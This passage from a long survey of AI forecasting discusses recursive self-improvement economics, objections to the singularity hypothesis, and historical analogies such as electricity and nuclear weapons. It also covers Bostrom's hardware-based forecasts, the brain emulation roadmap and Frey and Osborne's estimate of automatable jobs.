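Ord explains how several recent models change this by letting AI do the research. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the stock of computers, so that the AI workforce is L = C·A. If C stays fixed, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). This is the equation g = s·y^B again, with B = λ − β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, and progress accelerates if the extra workers speed up research more than the harder problems slow it down.

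### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the loop would run for long. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, and that its defenders haven't supplied it.

His evidence that ideas get harder to find includes a study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This is a serious problem for an economy with a fixed number of researchers, but less clearly so for one that can run researchers as software, because their number would grow. The outcome depends on whether λ is larger than β, which the chip figure alone doesn't show.

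Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If half the time in a research project goes on thinking and half on waiting for experiments, AI that made the thinking instantaneous would only double the project's speed. Physical limits must also stop the process eventually, though that doesn't tell us how far it could go first.

Finally, Thorstad argues that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear improvement in what computers can do, for instance in chess. This is his weakest objection, because it depends on the scale used to measure improvement. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic. A program whose rating rises by the same amount every year exponentially increases its odds of beating a fixed opponent. Intelligence has no agreed scale, so it is often unclear whether progress is linear or exponential.

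Together, the objections make a good case against assuming that AI will improve itself without limit. They are weaker against a limited acceleration. If world growth rose from 3 to 10 percent a year for a few decades and then hit a bottleneck, the economy would change enormously even if Thorstad is right about superintelligence.

### Measuring the loop inside AI companies

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI now contributes enough to AI research for progress to keep accelerating even if the companies stopped adding staff and computers. They multiply three quantities:

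- how much extra research effort improves algorithms
- how much better AI adds to research effort
- how much better algorithms improve AI

All three are elasticities, which give the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 percent. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates by itself.

They set the first at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They set the third at 6.5, measuring AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15 percent.

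Cunningham and colleagues' best evidence on the actual figure comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and, according to evidence from that time, may not have made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. That is below the threshold, even though Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high.

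But the threshold is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which lowers the threshold in their formula to about 7 percent. The loop would then already sustain itself. Another estimate, for small models, is 1.5-fold a year, which raises the threshold above 40 percent. The 9 percent is also an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

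There is some evidence for Thorstad's bottlenecks too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and the rest on the final training of models. If better AI researchers need more experiments to test their ideas, a shortage of computers could hold them back. AI may also improve some parts of the process much faster than others, causing a spurt of progress that ends when the slower parts become the constraint.

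*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation with all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors automated, growth becomes infinite within six years. This is compatible with the finding that the loop is too weak today, because Cunningham and colleagues estimate what partial automation of software research has achieved so far.

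Ord expects something less extreme. AI would speed up each round of research until the rounds could get no shorter. Progress would then settle at a new, much faster exponential rate before eventually levelling off. On a very long-run graph, this would look much like one of Hanson's jumps, even though a feedback loop produced it.

A faster loop inside AI companies might also do little for the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is likely to improve first at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, and that these skills may not carry over to messier work. They cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 business executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years,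 or less than half a percentage point a year.

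## Comparing AI with earlier technologies

New technologies often bring only small gains at first, and these are a poor guide to the size of later gains. In 1900 electricity had not raised productivity in most American factories, but by 1929 electric motors drove most of their machines. Researchers who compare AI with earlier technologies are trying to learn whether it will spread as slowly as electricity did, and what might make it spread faster.

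### Garfinkel's argument

In his chapter on AI and history, Garfinkel treats AI first as a general purpose technology, with broad but gradual effects, and then as a possible revolution on the scale of farming or industry. The two views are compatible, because AI could spread gradually for decades, as electricity did, and then, once it could do most jobs, change society as deeply as farming did. Slow adoption today is therefore weak evidence against a later revolution.

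AI could also matter less than electricity. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) point out that some inventions, such as the light bulb, speed up productivity growth only while people are adopting them. After that, output per hour stays higher but grows no faster than before. General purpose technologies raise growth for longer because they prompt many further inventions.

### How electricity reached the factory

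Thomas Edison built generating stations in Manhattan and London in 1881, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, and electric motors were driving factory machines about two years later. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) compared the slow spread of electricity that followed with a puzzle of his own time, when computers seemed to be everywhere except in the productivity statistics. He wrote that an observer in 1900 might have said the same of dynamos, or electric generators.

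In 1899 only 3 percent of American homes had electric light. It took roughly two more decades for half of homes to have it and for electric motors to supply half of factory power. Devine (1983) traces the switch to electric motors in factories through to its completion.

| Date | Electric motors as a share of capacity for driving factory machinery | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1884 | First motors in use | Devine |
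| 1899 | Under 5 percent | David |
| About 1920 | About 50 percent | David |
| 1929 | About 78 percent | Devine |

The delay had a lot to do with factory design. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a shaft, and belts carried the motion from the shaft to every machine. According to the History News Network, the belts all ran at the same speed, and the factory had several floors built around the engine.

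A factory owner could replace the steam engine with a large electric motor and keep the shafts and belts, but Ding and Dafoe (2021) note in *Engines of Power* that this did very little for energy efficiency. The main gains came when each machine had its own motor, because the owner could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and run only the ones he needed. This required a new layout, better machine tools and often a new building. It also helped to have a nearby power company selling cheap electricity, which depended on another invention, the steam turbine. An owner whose old factory still worked well therefore had good reason to wait.

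Productivity followed the same timetable. In American manufacturing, output relative to inputs of labour and capital grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, as one would expect from a technology that nearly every factory could use, although the timing alone doesn't prove that electricity was responsible.

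Steam was also slow to raise productivity. Kishtainy cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that it did so noticeably only after 1830, partly because the industries that used it were at first a small part of the economy. An industry that makes up 2 percent of the economy and becomes 10 percent more productive every year adds only 0.2 percentage points to overall growth.

Only some of these causes of delay apply to AI. Most firms don't need a new building to use it, and a company can give millions of people access to a new model overnight. Firms do still have to redesign jobs, find ways to check the results and satisfy regulators. But unlike a dynamo, an AI system that could do most human work could also do much of the planning and retraining. The more of that work it can do, the less its adoption should resemble electricity's.

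A forecaster who uses the history of electricity to predict when AI will raise productivity must choose a starting year for AI. Electricity's productivity boom began about 35 years after the first factory motors. The same delay would put AI's boom around 2057 if counted from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, but around 1990 if counted from the first AI programs of the 1950s.

### Electricity in war

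Ding and Dafoe apply the theory of general purpose technologies to military power. Scholars of military innovation mostly study single weapons, and one review of 60 cases does not mention electricity.

Ding and Dafoe require a general purpose technology to have a variety of uses as well as many users. Nearly every industry uses screws, but only to fasten things together, so screws do not qualify. Aircraft do not qualify either, although they changed warfare enormously. Electricity easily qualifies. Armed forces used it for searchlights, telegraphs, submarine engines and radio jamming, and by 1914 about half of the British battle fleet could fire its guns together from a central control.

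This variety makes the effects hard to foresee. People first used steam engines only to pump water out of mines, and in the late 1940s the US Department of Commerce estimated in a survey that about 100 mainframe computers would meet the country's needs. Nuclear fission had far fewer military uses, so the weapon was easier to foresee, though its effects on relations between states were not.

Much of electricity's military effect was indirect, because it made factories more productive and so let countries make more weapons. Ding and Dafoe therefore expect general purpose technologies to favour countries with a strong civilian industry in them. They reject the earlier argument that commercial technologies such as AI would spread easily and narrow the gaps between armed forces, because a country could not electrify its army just by buying a dynamo. Russia was the first to use electronic countermeasures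 in combat, in 1904, but it had too few electrical firms and engineers to make full use of electricity. Its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

Russia might have been slow to adopt any new military technology. To check this, Ding and Dafoe also compare how Russia and Britain adopted submarines, which arrived at about the same time but were not a general purpose technology. This is a sensible control, but a comparison of two countries is weak evidence, especially because Russia went through two revolutions and a civil war between 1904 and 1930.

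If they are right, the largest military effects of AI will come late and partly through ordinary industry, so forecasts that concentrate on autonomous weapons cover too little of the problem.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known recent case for slow effects in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They divide the path from invention to social effect into four stages. In a presentation of the essay, Narayanan illustrates the stages with software: researchers develop large language models, companies turn them into products such as code editors, individuals use the products to make simple apps, and eventually software becomes extremely personalised. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage has its own speed limit, and that better models don't remove the limits on later stages.

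Air traffic control is one of their examples of such a limit. It still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernising. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that "normal" does not mean unimportant or predictable. They compare AI to electricity and expect AI to have profound effects.

*AI 2027* presents the main opposing view. In this scenario from the same year, AI systems take over AI research and soon far exceed human abilities. The crucial question on this view is whether AI can improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor think self-improvement would not be enough, because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie largely outside the AI system. In a footnote, however, they acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

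Narayanan and Kapoor cite an opponent's record to support the distinction between technical progress and social effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a forecast of the years to 2026. They call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say he was mostly wrong about the social effects, which he has conceded. This is only one forecast, but it is rare for the same person to predict both technical progress and social effects and for someone to check the results.

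Their other evidence concerns how people use AI once they have access to it. OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, to ChatGPT in 2024. Almost a year later, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

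These numbers show that access can far exceed use, but the first example also shows that an obstacle to use can disappear quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, ChatGPT began to choose the type of model automatically, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of thinking models increased dramatically. Users adapted once the product improved, without needing decades to do so. Hospitals and courts will probably be harder to change than an app.

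Evidence from 2026 fits the slow view so far, at least outside the AI companies. Most of the executives in the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite had seen no effect on their firms, while Anthropic's engineers reported large gains in their own productivity. Both results also fit the sudden-break view, in which the break begins inside AI companies and reaches other firms later. Later evidence would distinguish the two views only if the gains in AI companies kept growing for many years while the rest of the economy barely changed, or if the rest of the economy changed quickly without the slow reorganisation that electricity required.

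Other critics object to using past technologies as the reference class for AI. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor wrongly infer that AI is like past technologies from the claim that effects arrive gradually. The inference is indeed invalid, since the Industrial Revolution was also gradual but was not normal. But the disagreement is partly about which question to ask. The critic grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035, and is more interested in whether AI might change what it means to be human.

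How urgently governments need to act also depends on which comparison is right. If AI follows the path of electricity, laws and institutions have time to adjust. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) warns that if AI breaks with the past, familiar trends and the usual tools of government could soon be obsolete. The table gives the economic forecast that goes with each comparison and some evidence that would count against it.

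| AI resembles | Expected effect on growth | Evidence against the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The light bulb | A temporary rise while people adopt AI | AI keeps prompting new inventions after most firms have adopted it |
| Electricity | Little for decades, followed by broad gains | Many industries make large gains before they reorganise |
| The Industrial Revolution | A lasting move to a much higher rate | AI can do most jobs, but growth stays near its old rate |

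### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) examines how often technologies have improved suddenly. It measures each jump by how many years early it came, given the earlier rate of progress. For example, if a measure had been rising by 2 a year and a new technology raised it from 600 to 800 in five years, that rise would normally have taken 100 years, so the technology arrived 95 years early.

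The researchers looked for promising cases, found historical data for 38 trends and measured the jumps in them. They called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years of progress, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out. They found 63 events that had put some trend at least ten years ahead, but only ten that had caused a large and robust jump. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, contained at least one such jump.

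The largest clear example is nuclear weapons. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that over about a thousand years explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful, a jump worth some 7,000 years of earlier progress. She lists four features of the case that may help to explain it:

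- The weapons used a newly discovered source of energy.
- The United States spent about $23 billion (in 2018 dollars) on developing them.
- By the time scientists understood that such weapons were possible, they were already worth a huge effort.
- A chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, and below that amount there is no explosion.

AI has attracted huge investment but does not involve a new source of energy. It might have something like a critical mass, because a system that can do a whole job unsupervised could be worth far more than one that can do 95 percent of it.

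Thresholds also explain some of the jumps. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it can cross the Atlantic only if it is travelling extremely fast when its engines stop. The first one that could do so, in 1957, was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace notes that someone who had followed the steady improvement of rockets could have predicted this.

The 32 percent is too high as a base rate for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends they expected to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a discussion on LessWrong, uses a different sample of 50 technologies and estimates that about four, or 8 percent, would have a large and robust jump. In the AI Impacts data, a trend had on average about one such jump per thousand years, or a 1 percent chance per decade. But some of the trends cover long periods with very few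 measurements, in which a jump would be easy to miss.

The result also depends on the curve one expects. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and was 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But warships had been growing superexponentially, on a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. That growth did not continue, and it seems to have taken about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

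AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018. It also found none for AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and set off the current wave of AI research, though it had only two earlier years of results for comparison. These cases make a sudden jump in AI seem less likely, but they cover two narrow skills, and neither skill allowed a machine to replace a whole worker.

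A jump in performance may also have little effect on society. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years. The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, was equivalent to about 2,000 years of progress at the previous rate in sending short messages, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month. Conversely, nuclear weapons transformed world politics, even though AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they were a cheaper way to produce an explosion.

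### What the comparisons can teach governments

Researchers also use historical cases to learn how people have tried to control dangerous technologies. At FHI, Ord studied the development of the atomic bomb, and Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal in 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Such studies can be useful even if AI turns out to be quite unlike the bomb, because they concern how rival governments behave when the stakes are high.

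*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study by Vermeer (2024), compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these cases largely because influential people were already using them as models. For example, Sam Altman had suggested an international body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency, while others wanted AI to be as open as the internet, or wanted a moratorium like the one biologists observed in the 1970s.

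Vermeer concludes that the right model depends on what kind of AI people build. The nuclear model suits AI that is very dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on physical things that inspectors can monitor. The internet model suits AI that poses little risk. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, he looks to genetic engineering, where the first moratorium worked because a fairly small group of researchers agreed on the risks. In 2015 scientists called for a moratorium on editing human embryos until they could agree on how to do it safely and ethically, but a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, before they had reached agreement.

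Encryption is mainly a cautionary example. The US government tried to restrict the spread of encryption software and failed, because software is easy to copy and American law protects free speech. Vermeer expects any policy that depends on controlling the distribution of AI models to face similar problems.

Efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons were more successful than many people at the time expected. In the 1960s President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. Vermeer stresses that the controls worked mainly on physical things, such as uranium, test explosions and missiles, since knowledge was much harder to contain. The nearest equivalents for AI are the advanced chips that developers use to train large models. The United States already restricts their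 export. If people learned to build dangerous systems with far fewer chips, the nuclear model would be much less useful.

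## Forecasts from hardware trends and physical limits

Computing power is easier to forecast than the spread of a technology, because it has grown quickly and fairly regularly since the 1940s. A forecaster who knows how much computing a task needs can extend the trend to estimate when computers will be fast enough. Bostrom did this for human-level AI in 1997, and about a decade later he and Sandberg did it in more detail for whole brain emulation.

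### Bostrom's calculation

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) starts from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Bostrom took Moore's law to mean that speed doubles every 12 or 18 months, and he used two figures for the computing speed of the brain.

The higher figure comes from counting signals. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses (connections to other neurons). Bostrom assumed that each synapse carries 100 signals a second and that each signal contains 5 bits. He gave the product as 10^17 operations per second, although it is 2.5 × 10^17. The lower figure, 10^14, comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who worked out how much computing a robot needs to detect edges in an image, as the retina does, and scaled this up to the whole brain.

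If the brain needs C operations per second, today's best computer performs C0, and speed doubles every D years, the wait is:

t = D × log2(C/C0)

Moravec's figure is 67 times the speed of the 1997 machine. Reaching it takes 6.1 doublings, or about six years at the faster rate and nine at the slower one. The table repeats the calculation for larger brains.

| Brain's computing power (operations per second) | Doublings after 1997 | Year, doubling every 12 months | Year, doubling every 18 months |
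|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 |
| 10^17 (Bostrom) | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 |
| 10^18 (ten times Bostrom's figure) | 19.3 | 2017 | 2027 |
| 10^20 (a thousand times Bostrom's figure) | 26.0 | 2024 | 2037 |

Bostrom's own dates were 2004 to 2008 for the lower figure and 2015 to 2024 for the higher one. The later range fits the unrounded 2.5 × 10^17.

A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the date by only 3.3 to 5 years, and a thousandfold error by 10 to 15. Errors in the growth rate matter more because they accumulate with every doubling. If speed had doubled every 24 months, computers would not have reached 10^17 operations per second until about 2030.

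Bostrom thought Moore's law had little predictive power more than about fifteen years ahead, or after 2012. All his dates for the higher figure are later than that, so by his own standard only the lower figure gave a well-supported forecast.

### Enough hardware and no brain

The hardware arrived when forecast, and very few twenty-year technology forecasts are as accurate. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second by October 2005, and the American supercomputer Summit passed 10^17 in 2018.

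Neither machine was intelligent. Bostrom knew that hardware would not be enough, and allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get access to computers of this size. For the software, he expected neuroscientists to discover the brain's basic learning rules. He offered "a wild guess" that this would take about fifteen years, but they had not done so by 2012.

Developers instead made progress by training large artificial neural networks with backpropagation, a method that traces a network's errors backwards to calculate how to adjust each connection. Bostrom had written that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. Although he was right that AI had been short of hardware, he was wrong about which software would make use of it.

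In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had only set out the case for expecting superintelligence by 2033, and that he put the probability of it arriving by then at less than 50 percent.

### The brain emulation roadmap

The computing power needed to emulate a brain depends on how much of its detail must be copied. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) collected published estimates ranging from 10^12 to 10^28 operations per second. The highest estimate is 53 doublings above the lowest, a gap that hardware would take 53 to 80 years to cover at Bostrom's two rates.

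Their roadmap grew out of a workshop that FHI held in Oxford in May 2007. It distinguishes a simulation, which reproduces what a system does, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes. To emulate a brain, researchers would not need to understand intelligence. They would need a complete list of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part affects the others. Sandberg and Bostrom divided the work into three capabilities:

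- Scanning means preserving a brain, slicing it extremely thinly and imaging every slice.
- Translation means turning the images into a model, by tracing each cell from slice to slice, finding the synapses and estimating how each one behaves.
- Simulation means running the model on a computer, with a virtual body and surroundings.

Brain emulation can work only if small details stop mattering at some scale. Computers have this property, so a programmer can emulate an old games console by copying what happens to its bits, without modelling the electric currents in its chips. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, and accept that emulation is infeasible if brains lack it. They list eleven possible levels of detail, from brain modules down to quantum states. Most workshop participants expected one of levels 4 to 6 to be enough.

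| Level of detail | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) | Earliest year, supercomputer trend | Earliest year, ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4: individual neurons firing | 10^18 | 8,000 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5: electrical states within each neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6: concentrations of chemicals as well | 10^25 | 1 million | 2044 | 2087 |
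| 10: single molecules | 10^43 | 3.1 × 10^14 | 2111 | 2201 |

Each year listed is when enough processing power would be available. Moving from level 4 to level 6 delays that date by 25 years on one trend and 45 on the other, so the date depends more on which level is needed, an unanswered question about biology, than on any detail of chip design.

The roadmap presents both sets of dates as the years when $1 million would buy enough computing power. But the supercomputer dates start from Roadrunner, a 2008 machine that cost about $100 million. At the roadmap's own price for supercomputing, those dates should be about seven years later.

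Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough. On the slower trend, this requires a $1 billion project, which would bring the date forward from 2068 to about 2049.

The table gives precise dates only for computer hardware, the easiest part of the project to predict, and none for the scanning or the translation. The roadmap explains that computers would improve anyway because people buy them, whereas few researchers were working on problems such as inferring what a synapse does from a picture of it. Progress on those problems was the hardest to forecast.

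### What brain researchers have achieved since

The supercomputer forecast was slightly too optimistic. Frontier became the first machine to reach 10^18 operations per second on the standard speed test in 2022, three years after the date given in the roadmap.

Brain scanning has improved greatly. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), mapping one neuron and its connections cost about $16,500 in the first such project, on the worm *C. elegans*, and costs roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Researchers now have complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains. But at $100 each, mapping the 10^11 neurons of a human brain would cost $10 trillion, and mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace. The largest piece of human brain imaged so far at the resolution these maps require is about a cubic millimetre, and people have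 fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

Memory and communication between chips are now bigger hardware problems for brain simulation than processing power. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes about 10^14 operations per second, which a single modern graphics chip can supply. The simulation also needs one or two terabytes of memory, and the largest such chip has 0.288 terabytes. It therefore has to run on several chips that exchange signals quickly enough to keep up. In 1997, Bostrom considered memory but decided that a forecaster could concentrate on processing speed.

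The worm is better evidence that hardware was never the only problem. It has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. In 2008, when computers could already handle far larger nervous systems, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate. Yet current worm models reproduce only particular behaviours. The map doesn't show how strongly each connection acts, and researchers have recorded only about half of the worm's neurons at once.

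Some of the missing information may lie outside the wiring. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) summarises a meeting of thirty researchers in Oxfordshire, which Sandberg co-chaired. One of them, Barry Bentley, reported that synapses connect only about 1 percent of the pairs of worm neurons whose activity is correlated. He argued that signals outside the synapses play a large role. The figure probably overstates that role, because two neurons can also be correlated through a third. But Bentley added that most of the worm's receptors for signalling chemicals are on cells that have no synapse with the cell releasing the chemical. Another speaker, Renaud Jolivet, objected that emulation plans ignore glial cells, the brain's other main cell type, whose part in computation nobody can yet model well.

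Expectations at the workshop varied widely. Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome suggested that uploading a human brain might be possible within five years. The participants gave their second prize, of $2,000, to a proposal to find the simplest possible set of neurons, upload it and check that a memory had survived, which had still not been done fifteen years after the roadmap.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems said it had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon connected a model of more than 125,000 neurons to a virtual body, which performed several behaviours. Critics were unconvinced. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that Eon combined existing models of the brain and the body, and asks how the brain model could control the body without a model of the spinal cord.

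Two weeks later the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues posted *The digital sphinx*, a preprint describing a deliberately absurd system in which a network with a worm's wiring controls a fly's body. They trained the system by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful movements. If training can make a worm's wiring move a fly's legs, lifelike movement is very weak evidence that anyone has copied a fly's brain correctly. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, responded to the Eon claim by calling for agreed standards of success. Without such standards, even a forecaster with a perfect model of progress could not specify which event a predicted date refers to.

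### Exploratory engineering and molecular manufacturing

Exploratory engineers work out what physics allows instead of relying on a trend. Drexler's main subject was molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build objects by putting molecules in chosen places. In 1992 he described a computer that such machines could make. Its switches are stiff rods a few billionths of a metre wide, and one rod either blocks another or lets it slide past.

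Drexler chose moving parts for the rod computer because engineers can analyse them with well-understood mechanics, whereas the behaviour of electronic parts that small is harder to calculate. This cautious design may not be the best computer of its size, but if it would work, the best possible design must be at least as good, so the method gives a lower bound on what is possible.

The bound depends on the analysis being right, which nobody can check by testing the machine because it cannot be built. Sandberg and Bostrom adopted a safeguard from the computer scientist Nick Szabo. He holds that designers of a theoretical technology should list every assumption that has not been tested in a laboratory and propose experiments to test each one. He thinks nobody should base an important decision on the design until they have done this.

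Bostrom observed that feasibility studies show at best what will happen if people want it to happen, and not when. More than thirty years after Drexler published his design for the rod computer, nobody has built one, or the machines needed to make it. This doesn't refute Drexler, whose claim was about physics, but anyone who had read that claim as a forecast that the computer would be built soon would have been badly wrong.

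Each generation of ordinary chips was useful enough to sell, and the sales helped pay for the next, an advantage that has little to do with physical limits. Molecular manufacturing needs a long series of tools before it yields its most valuable products, and someone has to fund each tool. A forecaster estimating when it will arrive should therefore look for useful intermediate products as well as examine the final design.

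Physics also sets upper limits. One estimate in the roadmap puts the brain's memory at 10^8432 bits, which must be wrong because it far exceeds the most information that physics allows in an object of that size. Exponential growth in computing must also end, since even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light occupies a volume that grows only with the cube of time. But this growth may stop long before then. Sandberg and Bostrom expected heat to become a serious problem for large computers after 10 to 20 years, and thought that weaker demand or rising factory costs were more likely to end the growth than a failure to find new technology.

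### Measuring AI systems instead of brains

Many forecasters now start from existing AI systems. The research organisation Epoch AI, for example, estimates how many operations developers used to train each major model. Forecasters can then compare this training compute with what the models can do, without having to know how much computing a brain does.

Forecasts from hardware trends also require a forecast of software progress, because better algorithms get the same result from less computing. Cunningham and colleagues listed a lower estimate of 1.5-fold and a higher estimate of tenfold for the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. Algorithms would become a thousand times as efficient in three years at the higher rate and in 17 years at the lower. Uncertainty about software now affects a forecast about as much as a thousandfold error in Bostrom's estimate of the brain's computing power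 would.

These forecasts also need a target, but no score on the Epoch Capabilities Index marks the point at which AI could do most jobs. METR's scale is easier to interpret. Its researchers measure how long tasks take skilled people, then find the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time.

Bostrom's formula also applies to task length. Suppose a system can do tasks that take a person eight hours, and the target is a working year of 2,000 hours, which is 250 times as long, or eight doublings away. If task length doubles every three months, the wait is two years, and if it doubles every seven months, the wait is nearly five. If the target is instead ten years of work, the wait grows by another 10 to 23 months.

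This calculation doesn't require a theory of the brain, but it assumes that the trend continues far beyond the tasks anyone has tested. Tasks that take people months are expensive to set up and time, so there are the fewest measurements for the long tasks that matter most to the forecast. Test tasks also tend to have clear instructions and results that are easy to check, unlike much of what people do at work. And if a system completes only half of its year-long tasks, an employer who can't tell which ones succeeded would have to check them all.

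## Estimating which jobs could be automated

Most jobs combine many kinds of task, so knowing the longest task an AI system can complete doesn't show which jobs it could take over. To estimate that, researchers usually start with descriptions of what workers do, then judge how much of that work machines could do. The best-known estimate, published in Oxford in 2013, is that 47 percent of American jobs are at high risk of automation.

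The study of jobs, by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne, came from the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, which began in 2011 with a grant to analyse long-range technological change and its possible social effects. The Oxford Martin School, in *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology*, describes a group that looked thirty to fifty years ahead and included philosophers, economists, AI researchers and specialists in nanotechnology and genomics. The programme overlapped heavily with FHI, and the School lists Bostrom's *Superintelligence* among the programme's selected research. Frey and Osborne thanked Bostrom, Sandberg and Armstrong for suggestions.

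### From 70 labels to 702 occupations

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated occupations' risk of automation from their descriptions in O*NET, a database developed for the US Department of Labor. O*NET lists the tasks people do in each occupation and rates the skills and abilities the work requires on standard scales. The example of bookkeeping clerks shows how the method works.

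Frey and Osborne first read the task descriptions with a group of machine learning researchers, drawing on a workshop in Oxford's engineering department. They labelled by hand the 70 occupations they felt most confident about. An occupation counted as automatable only if the best equipment of the day could do all its tasks, given enough data. They judged 37 occupations automatable, including cashiers, loan officers and taxi drivers, and 33 not automatable, including nurses, lawyers and plumbers. They did not label bookkeeping clerks, so the clerks' score comes entirely from the later steps.

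Next, Frey and Osborne chose nine O*NET ratings to represent what they saw as the main engineering obstacles to automation:

- Perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and how often people work in cramped spaces.
- Creative intelligence: originality and knowledge of the fine arts.
- Social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

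Screwing in a light bulb, for example, requires a low level of manual dexterity, packing oranges quickly requires a medium level, and performing open-heart surgery requires a high level.

They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to predict the labels from the nine ratings. It gives each occupation a number f, which can be any size, and converts it into a probability:

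P = 1/(1 + e^(−f))

An f of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent. Occupations with similar ratings get a similar f, so an unlabelled occupation's score depends largely on the labelled ones it resembles. Bookkeeping clerks scored 0.98, which corresponds to an f of about 3.9. This score is the model's estimate of the probability that the whole occupation is automatable, not the share of the work that machines could do or the share of clerks they could replace.

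Finally, Frey and Osborne classified every occupation that scored above 0.7 as high risk and counted the people who worked in those occupations in 2010. The count therefore included all bookkeeping clerks, whatever tasks each of them did. The total was some 65 million jobs, or 47 percent of about 138 million.
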